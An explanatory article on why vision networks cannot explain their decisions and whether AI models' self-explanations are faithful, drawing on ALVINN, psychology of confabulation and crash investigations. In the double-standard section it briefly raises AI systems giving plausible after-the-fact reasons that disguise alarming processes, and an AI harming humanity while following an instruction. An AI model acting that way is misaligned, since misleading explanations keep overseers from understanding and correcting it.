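# Why a Machine Vision System Cannot Say What It Was Thinking, and Whether AI Models Can Explain Their Own Decisions

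## How a vision network decides, and why it has no answer to "why?"

A vision network is a neural network that turns the pixels of a camera image into labels, object positions or driving commands. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Self-driving cars depend on such networks to find the road and the things on it. After a crash, investigators can ask a human driver what they saw and why they acted as they did, but a plain vision network cannot answer. Newer AI models can answer in fluent sentences, but their explanations may not describe what caused the decision. Researchers call the study of this problem *interpretability* or *explainability*, and the problem is about as old as the use of neural networks on the road.

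### The swerve at the bridge

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a Humvee to steer itself. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), took in camera images while a person drove, learned within minutes to reproduce the person's steering, and then took over. On one drive, the Humvee came to a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash by grabbing the wheel. He recalled the episode 25 years later for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which places it on city streets. But his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), places the bridge on a four-lane divided highway. The network had trained on two miles of that highway and had driven about four miles alone. The bridge had concrete barriers along its edge, where the camera had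 until then shown the grass of the median.

ALVINN could not explain why it steered a particular way, because its only output was a row of 30 units, each representing one steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Pomerleau had to find the cause himself or, as he told Scientific American, "open up the black box and figure out what it was thinking".

He had one advantage over anyone who tries this today because his network was tiny. ALVINN shrank each camera image to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through four internal units to the steering outputs. In *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides on the thesis, Waibel counted 3,994 connections in all.

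Pomerleau ran the network on 180 highway images that it had not trained on, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left where there was normally grass. On those 32, the average steering error more than doubled. He then drew a picture of the connection strengths, or *weights*, between the pixels and the four internal units. The strong ones came from the upper corners of the image, and the network largely ignored the centre and bottom, where most of the road was. Throughout the two-mile training drive, the left edge of the picture had contained only grass, which appeared as a dark triangle. The size of the triangle was an excellent guide to steering, because the bigger it was, the further left the vehicle had drifted and the more it needed to turn right. The network had learned to steer by the grass, which was missing on the bridge.

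The repair supports the diagnosis. Pomerleau first tried adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to stop a network from relying on incidental details in its examples, but the steering got worse. The speckle had blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the clearest thing in view. He then added, removed or recoloured one solid shape in three out of four presentations of a training image, usually near the upper corners, so that the roadside was no longer a reliable cue. The retrained network relied mainly on the painted line at the left of the lane. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without human help, a record at the time.

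Every step of that explanation came from Pomerleau. ALVINN supplied steering directions and, when he looked inside, numbers.

### From pixels to a label

A modern vision network is far larger, but an image passes through it in much the same way. Suppose a car's camera records a pale shape at the side of the road at dusk. The image reaches the network as a grid of numbers that give each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple mathematical rule to the total. The result is the unit's *activation*. The next layer does the same with the first layer's activations, and so on through the network. Units in the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, while units in later layers respond to larger arrangements of them. The units develop these roles during training,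 without anyone assigning them.

A network's final output depends on its task. PilotNet, a steering network from the chipmaker Nvidia, has nine layers: one that rescales the pixel values, five that slide small grids of weights across the image to pick out features, and three that combine the results into one number, the inverse of the car's turning radius. Its designers intended the last three layers as the controller. But *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) says that, because the whole network was trained at once, there is "no hard boundary" between the parts that extract features and the parts that steer.

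A network that labels objects ends instead with one score per label. Say that for the pale shape the scores are 1.2 for pedestrian, 1.6 for plastic bag and 0.3 for bicycle. Scores like these can take any value, even a negative one, so the network converts them into shares of a whole with a formula called *softmax*:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. According to course notes from Calvin University, the formula gets rid of negative values and makes the results add up to 1.

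| Label | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.2 | 3.32 | 34.5% |
| Plastic bag | 1.6 | 4.95 | 51.5% |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | 1.35 | 14.0% |
| Total | | 9.62 | 100% |

The network's label is "plastic bag", and a car that relied on the top label alone might not brake. Lecture notes from Stanford University define the largest softmax value, here 51.5%, as the network's *confidence*. Softmax rescales the scores so that they "look like probabilities", as a University of Illinois course page puts it, but it doesn't guarantee that a network with 51.5% confidence is right 51.5% of the time. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three leaves the percentages unchanged.

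The percentages show how strongly the network favours each label, but not why. Each score is a sum of contributions from the layer below, and the total doesn't show how much each unit contributed. Suppose only two units feed the score for "plastic bag", one that responds to crumpled texture and one that responds to empty grey road. The score would be 1.6 and the percentage 51.5% whether the texture contributed 1.4 and the road 0.2, or the reverse. The first would be a sensible basis for the label, but in the second case the network would be repeating ALVINN's mistake and labelling the background.

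MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* made the same distinction after two crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot: engineers can design a network to report its confidence, but it is much harder to work out how the network reached its decision. Pomerleau gave ALVINN a sort of confidence measure. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, he added a second set of outputs and trained them to redraw the camera image from the network's internal activations, expecting a poor copy when the road was unlike the ones in training. This measure could have shown that the bridge was unfamiliar, but not that the network was relying on the grass.

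### What the network lacks

To answer "why?", a plain vision network would need at least four things it does not have: an output for reasons, training that rewards true reports, a lasting record of its activations, and a representation of itself as the thing that decides.

The most obvious obstacle is that these networks have no output for reasons. PilotNet outputs only a turning radius, and a labelling network outputs only scores. A reporter from Time once rode in the Humvee while ALVINN lurched across two lanes and on to the gravel shoulder, and the only explanation came from Pomerleau, who said, "I guess he's a little confused." Engineers could add an output for each reason they can think of, but the real reason may not be on their list. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave Scientific American the example of a network trained on old mammograms that learns to predict cancer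 from features doctors have never identified, which no one could have labelled in advance.

The deeper difficulty comes from training. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described an Nvidia network that learned to steer with "only the human steering angle as the training signal". They regarded this as a strength, because the network's internal parts could organise themselves around driving well rather than meet intermediate goals that people had picked. But this kind of training scores only the steering angle, not what the network based it on. A network that steers by the lane markings and one that steers by the grass score equally well as long as both match the human driver.

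Engineers usually cannot reward a network for giving true reasons as well, because they would first need to know what those reasons were. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot write the correct answers that such training would require. The paper is about language software, but its argument applies equally to images. The exception is when researchers plant the cause themselves and so know what a true report would be, as in some of the newer experiments on language models.

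ALVINN also had no memory of earlier images, because it received only the current one and had no connections that could carry anything over. Each new frame's activations replaced those of the frame before. The weights survive, but they were the same before and after the bridge, so they hold no trace of the swerve. Engineers can save the activations if they plan ahead. This would have been easy for ALVINN, since four internal units at the camera's 30 images a second produce only 120 numbers a second.

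Someone still has to interpret the evidence in a log like that. Pomerleau's attempts show how much work this takes even in a very small network. He slid and turned the road in the input image and recorded how each internal unit responded. In one network, two of the four units seemed harmful because they suppressed the correct steering direction for almost every road. He didn't see that they were useful for suppressing bad answers until he examined their effect on a wrong direction. In another network, he found strong weights from one edge of the image that he called "puzzling" and could not fit into his account.

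The fourth gap is that a plain vision network has no known counterpart to the "I" in a driver's statement "I thought it was a plastic bag", where "I" is the subject to which the driver attributes the thought. ALVINN did represent something about its own situation, since a unit that responded to a road on the left of the image in effect registered that the vehicle had drifted to the right. But the task did not require it to represent that there was a controller, that the controller had just chosen to turn left, or that it had chosen so because of the grass. Training measured only steering error, and representing these things would not have reduced it.

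### Adding a voice

An obvious remedy is to attach a language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary sentences. To see how far this would help, we can separate two qualities that people tend to confuse when they call an explanation good.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the listener. "The car braked because of the pedestrian" is faithful if the network responded to the pedestrian, so that the car would not have braked had the pedestrian been erased from the image. A passenger who sees a pedestrian at the kerb will find the sentence plausible even if the network braked for a shadow. These definitions have been stable for years, and a 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, separates the two along the same lines as Jacovi and Goldberg.

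Suppose ALVINN had carried a language model trained on the explanations human drivers give for their manoeuvres. After the bridge, the model might well have written "I steered away from the concrete barrier." Most people would have accepted that explanation, but it would have been false, or at best half true, because the problem was the missing grass. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed this arrangement, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations, and concluded that plausibility dominates while "there is no faithfulness guarantee".

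The language model supplies the output, one of the four missing things, but not the right training. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models give plausible explanations by default, because they learn from trillions of words and word fragments of human writing and training rewards them for human-like answers. The paper adds that later training on people's ratings may work against faithfulness, which makes sense if raters prefer answers that sound right. The language model doesn't supply the record either. If it receives only the camera image and the steering command, its explanation is a guess, like a passenger's guess at the driver's motives. The "I" it writes comes from human text and need not refer to anything in the network that turned the wheel.

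Engineers can go further and feed the activations themselves to the language model. This is better than having it guess without them, but its description may still not match the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems that translate a model's activations into text. It gives the example of a description saying that a model decided to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be unfaithful. The paper argues that any check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. This means deriving a prediction from the explanation, changing the state it mentions, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

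To run that check for the bridge, we can take an ordinary highway image with no barrier and paint the grass a bright colour. If the barrier caused the swerve, the steering should hardly change. If the missing grass caused it, the network should steer wrongly on an open road. This is a *counterfactual test*, and it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of how plausible the explanation sounds.

People can find an explanation useful even when it misrepresents how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights the words of a text on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system works. Jacovi and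 Goldberg considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when the stakes are legal. Their example was a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A court deciding who is to blame for a crash would be in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against expecting explanations to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the network did, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the network's behavior. They proposed measuring faithfulness by degrees, for particular models and kinds of input. This might show that a method is good enough for daylight motorway driving but useless on bridges, which is more helpful than knowing only that it fails somewhere.

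*Confabulation* is a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that was made up after the fact. For example, a driver who drifted out of lane while daydreaming might sincerely tell the police that he swerved to avoid a pothole. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the notion of plausibility in AI to the stories people tell afterwards to justify what they did.

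*Introspection* is reporting an internal state because of that state, not by guessing from outside evidence. A driver who says "I'm getting sleepy" is introspecting if the sleepiness itself causes the remark, but not if the driver is going by how often the car touches the white line. *Privileged access* is information about oneself that an observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack. The sleepy driver has it if a passenger who watched the same road and the same steering could not have known. A report can be correct without either, as when the driver correctly infers sleepiness from the white line, which the passenger could also have done.

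People have responded in four ways to a vision network's inability to explain its decisions. Some say that humans have no better insight into their own reasons, so it is unfair to demand it of a machine. Others would stop asking the network and reconstruct each failure from outside, as Pomerleau did, with logs, altered images and heat maps that mark the pixels a method scores as most important. A third group wants to build the explanation in, so that the decision has to pass through concepts a person can read. A fourth group would have the machine explain itself in words, an approach already being tested in driving models that write out their reasoning and then output a path for the car.

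## The view that people explain themselves no better

Some defenders of opaque machines argue that a driver who tells the police "I braked because I thought the child was about to run out" may be giving an explanation no more faithful than the one a language model would have written for ALVINN after the bridge. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in 2017 that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it may not be the true one. If he is right, requiring a machine to explain itself before trusting it with a car is a double standard, because human drivers have never met that requirement.

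The evidence for this view comes from psychology, and the best studies resemble the counterfactual test proposed for the bridge. The experimenter changes one thing, sees whether people behave differently, and compares the result with the reasons they give.

### Stockings, detergent and spilled coffee

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.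 They guessed that it came from people's habit of shopping around before they choose, which favours whatever they look at last.

The stockings did not differ, so their quality could not explain the preference for the right-hand side. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of those shoppers may have denied the influence of position only to avoid looking foolish. That worry applies less to another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers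 used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people arrive at such answers by consulting a theory about what usually causes what, rather than by looking inward. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself only why people generally enjoy parties. His explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and N. Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Five details varied from reader to reader, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how details like these would affect someone's judgment. The table gives the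 correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their judgment of intelligence but very inaccurate about the other three judgments. On all four, they agreed closely with outsiders who had no access to their minds and had seen almost none of the file. Even the readers' success with intelligence is therefore weak evidence of introspection, because the outsiders did just as well (their guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects). It is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded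 that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Researchers now apply this test for privileged access to language models as well as people.

Nisbett and Wilson also said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They claimed that whatever access people have to such influences was too poor to produce accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later, not that people could never report them. Philosophers still disagree about how much the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the study to show that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal. For instance, a shopper might be right that the last pair seemed finer to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

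### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Another weakness of the stocking study as evidence about individuals is that some people would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay, and nobody can tell which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one to the participant, who picked it up and, for some pairs, explained the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

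Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding every swap they identified in an interview afterwards, even those named by people who also picked out unchanged faces, raised the total to no more than 26%. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked. Extra time helped a little, but even people with unlimited time and two quite different faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot.

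Most people therefore justified a choice they had not made. Independent raters compared these justifications with those given for real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some were certainly confabulated, because they cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. A few showed traces of the real choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen it for the smile.

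When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had missed every swap, 84% still believed they would have spotted it. The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

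This is uncomfortable for an investigator who interviews drivers, because confident, detailed reasons sounded the same whether or not the speaker had made the choice. How often people confabulate in ordinary life is a separate question. Outside the experiment, the jam in a shopper's hand is normally the one she chose, so an explanation based on it will normally fit her choice. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting the exception, but called this a radical reading of their results. They were also sure that most participants would have noticed the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

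### Looking without seeing

Some drivers stop at a junction, look towards an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it. This is a closer parallel to a car mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag than the shoppers or card tricks are. Accident researchers call it a *looked-but-failed-to-see* error. The driver can honestly say, "I looked and I did not see him," but he cannot say why his visual system missed the rider. Perhaps the motorcycle was too narrow to stand out from the hedge behind it, or his eyes jumped past it, or he was expecting cars. He may suggest any of these to the police, but he would be inferring the cause, as they would, from the layout of the junction and what he knows about eyesight.

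Vision begins with cells in the retina that respond to light. Later cells, including those in the first visual area of the brain's cortex, respond to features such as edges and their orientation, and areas further on respond to shapes and objects. A vision network works in roughly the same order. The driver is aware of the result, which is a road with a motorcycle on it or an empty road. He does not experience the activity of the cells that detect edges as something he could describe, and PilotNet's steering output likewise contains no account of its first layer. If he misses the motorcycle, he does not see a gap where it should be, so nothing warns him that the result is wrong.

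Sceptics and optimists about introspection agree that people cannot observe the processes that produce their perceptions. Nisbett and Wilson thought it would be absurd to ask someone how much he had relied on the convergence of parallel lines to judge depth. They quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote in 1967 that the processes that construct what we perceive "never appear in consciousness, their products do". They also pointed out that people take in more than they store in memory, so something can affect a person who is later unable to report it. In one experiment by W. R. Wilson, people followed a voice in one ear while tones played in the other. Afterwards they said they had heard no tones, and they couldn't tell the tones they had been played from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

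The comparison with drivers is the strongest case for the double-standard argument. A plain vision network does for a car roughly what the visual system does for a driver, and neither can explain why it missed something. The network has an advantage, since engineers who have saved the camera images can run it again and examine every activation, while nobody can do the same with a driver's visual cortex.

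### People who did know how they chose

The argument is weaker for decisions than for perception. Choosing between two flats after some thought is different from failing to see a motorcycle, and newer evidence suggests that people know a good deal about how they make such choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films and then reported how they had chosen. In the other two, observers tried to work out how those participants had chosen.

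Each option came in a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. To find out how someone had really chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. The simplest one to write down gives each attribute a weight for how much it matters to the person and adds up the results:

value of a home = (weight of size × score for size) + (weight of kitchen × score for kitchen) + … and so on for all nine attributes

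Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.66. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, so its value is about 0.56, and the renter takes A. Another renter, who gives both features a weight of 1, gets 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B, and takes B. One choice fits many combinations of weights, but 100 choices rule out most of them. The fitted weights are the ones that best account for the whole set of choices.

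People also take shortcuts, and the models allowed for three of them. A person may decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or consider only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Different combinations of these shortcuts, including none at all, give six possible methods. The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew, and it recovered both correctly. Only about 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum. In many studies from the 1970s and 1980s, researchers had assumed that everybody did, so they could have marked people wrong for describing their shortcuts accurately.

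After the 100 choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The table compares their answers with the fitted models. A person guessing at random would name the correct method about 17% of the time.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | People who named the correct method |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 35% |
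| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 36% |
| Real films | 0.57 | 47% |

Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and only had to name it to score a perfect correlation. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. These results were also higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them.

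Comparing the participants with observers is the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers were offered a cash bonus for accuracy, which the participants never had. The participants still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to name the correct method. The participants therefore knew something about their choices that the observers could not work out from the same record.

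Accurate reports may not come from introspection. A participant might already know that she hates small flats, and report that instead of remembering how she weighed size in the experiment. Morris and colleagues found two signs against this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the participant's. Neither result rules out prior knowledge as the explanation. A stronger test would be to change how people choose in a way they could not have predicted, and check whether they report the change. This is hard to do with people, but researchers have since run a version of the study on language models, where they can set how much each factor counts in the model's choices.

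The experiment also made it easier for people to explain their choices than driving would. Participants saw the attributes as words in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas a driver may have half a second to brake and no list of attributes. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personality and ability measures the researchers tried predicted who would do well. The fitted weights are estimates, but errors in them would probably make people look less accurate than they were.

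The new results are compatible with the stocking study because the two experiments tested different things. The shoppers had no reason to think position was a factor in their choice, while the renters were reporting on factors they had in front of them. On this evidence, a driver's account of why she chose the motorway over the coast road deserves more trust than her account of why she failed to see a cyclist.

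### What a witness can still offer

Even Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have a "great storehouse of private knowledge". People know what they are attending to and what they feel, and they know their plans better than an observer does. After a crash, a driver can tell investigators that she was watching a van on her left, that she noticed the brake lights late, or that she was trying to reach the next exit. Investigators can use these details to decide where to look, even though they don't explain how her visual system works. ALVINN could not have supplied any of them because it had no memory and its only output was for steering.

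A witness can also answer questions nobody planned. A lawyer can ask when she first saw the brake lights, whether her phone was in her hand and why she told the ambulance crew something different, then compare her answers with phone records, skid marks and other witnesses' accounts. This works well for claims about events but is less reliable for claims about causes, as an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931 shows. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had helped them. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless,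 and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations of their own behavior to get worse with time, as they forget what was actually present and rely more on stock explanations. A driver who gives evidence a year after a crash may still be reliable about where she was going but not about what made her brake.

### Is it a double standard?

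People seem to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments that suggest this, and points out that judges, recruiters and doctors regularly make decisions without explaining how they reached them.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make the best-known argument for this view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They object to the kind of explanation regulators have in mind, which often involves opening up the system and tracing its internal processes, but not to a right to an explanation itself. Nobody asks this of a judge. We accept her account of what she believed and was trying to achieve, although her brain is also largely a black box and she may be mistaken about her own motives. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explanations in terms of beliefs and desires and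 explanations of how a thing's parts work together. They argue that if the first kind is enough to justify a prison sentence, it should be enough for a machine's decision. A stricter rule could keep accurate systems out of the fields where they would do the most good.

Some philosophers have replied that a malfunction is different, because explaining it usually means finding the part that went wrong. ALVINN's swerve at the bridge supports their view. "It believed the road turned" would have been a perfectly good explanation of the first kind, but it would not have led Pomerleau to the missing grass, and so would not have helped him repair the network.

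Another reply comes from the philosopher Scott Hill, who accepts in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are just as opaque as machines but argues that the hidden processes in people are at least familiar. They evolved slowly and in similar environments, they are much the same from one person to the next, and we have a long record of what they lead to. The hidden processes in AI systems change quickly and differ with the training data and the goals that designers set, so they may produce failures that no human would. Hill's examples range from new and better-hidden forms of racial discrimination to the fear that a powerful AI might destroy humanity while carrying out an instruction. He adds that if AI systems could give plausible reasons for their decisions afterwards, this could make things worse by disguising processes that would otherwise alarm people. He would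 apply the same caution to a new kind of person whose mind varied as much and changed as fast, so his standard is not biased in favour of humans.

A driving examiner relies on her familiarity with how people drive. She watches a learner for less than an hour and does not check whether he steers by the grass at the edge of the road, because people do not drive like that. She could not assume the same of a neural network. A learner's bad habits also affect only his own driving, while a fault in a network can affect every car that runs the same software.

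Hill's argument justifies asking more of machines, but it does not show that the machine itself must do the explaining. An engineer's diagnosis would address his concern equally well, while a fluent self-report might not. Some people would accept a good safety record instead of an explanation. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, took this position when it discussed research on the double standard, but stressed that trusting inscrutable algorithms requires clear evidence that they are more accurate than people. For driving, that evidence would have to include unusual stretches of road, like ALVINN's bridge, as well as ordinary ones.

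## The view that failures must be reconstructed from outside

Accident investigators recover whatever a machine recorded, study how its makers designed it, and work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. They do not expect the machine to explain itself. On this view, we lose little if a car cannot say why it hit someone, because a careful investigator would not have relied on its explanation anyway. A log does not change over time, and anyone with the same recording and software can repeat the analysis. But a log contains only what somebody decided to record, and the best-documented crash of an automated car shows how much that leaves out.

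### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, obtained recordings from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

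The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path and checked whether it would cross the car's planned path. The system was more than a plain vision network, but a wrong label could do the same damage as "plastic bag" in the earlier example.

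| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
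| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two design rules explain the right-hand column. Under the first, the software assigned each object a likely goal based on its label, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The second rule did more harm. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path, even though the woman had been walking steadily across the road. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted the crossing from her measured speed.

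At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency: avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

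The recorded speeds allow a rough check of how much the wrong predictions cost. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a steady deceleration of:

deceleration = v² ÷ (2 × d)

When the emergency began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it had to brake at a little over 8 metres per second squared, which is above Uber's limit. But 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane, the car was nearly 50 metres away and needed to brake at only about 4 metres per second squared. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, including the distance covered while the brakes built up, so a correct prediction at that moment would probably have saved her.

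The log also shows that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas an interview with a human driver often cannot establish whether the driver saw the person at all. The system reported no sensor failures. A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Investigators did not need access to any network's activations to reach these conclusions. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

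The NTSB attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This does not explain why the system chose "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6, or why it switched back and forth in between. The woman wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no reflectors on its wheels, and its headlight pointed across the road, away from the car. Any or none of these might have affected the labels. If the labelling software had learned from examples, as such software usually does, its code would not contain the reason for its choices.

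### A driver's statement and the car's data

A more recent crash shows how recordings can correct a human witness's account. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight at a junction where it had to turn right, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on.

He was partly right. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged the software but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Investigators who had only his statement would have started with the software. But the position of the pedal does not show why he pressed it. He may have mistaken it for the brake. Only he could say so, and Nisbett and Wilson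 found such accounts unreliable.

### What cars have to record

How much investigators can recover depends largely on the manufacturer. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways, killing three people. Both cars were using partial, or Level 2, automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. One set of data from the first car stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash. Investigators had forward-facing pictures from the second car, taken one second apart.

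The NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars to record data about partial automation, which leaves the evidence inconsistent and often out of reach of the police, regulators and even the carmakers. In April the NTSB (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require new Level 2 cars to record at least whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or would not engage, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related systems such as automatic braking. It also closed its 2017 recommendation that the Department of Transportation define the data investigators need, and marked the department's response as unacceptable.

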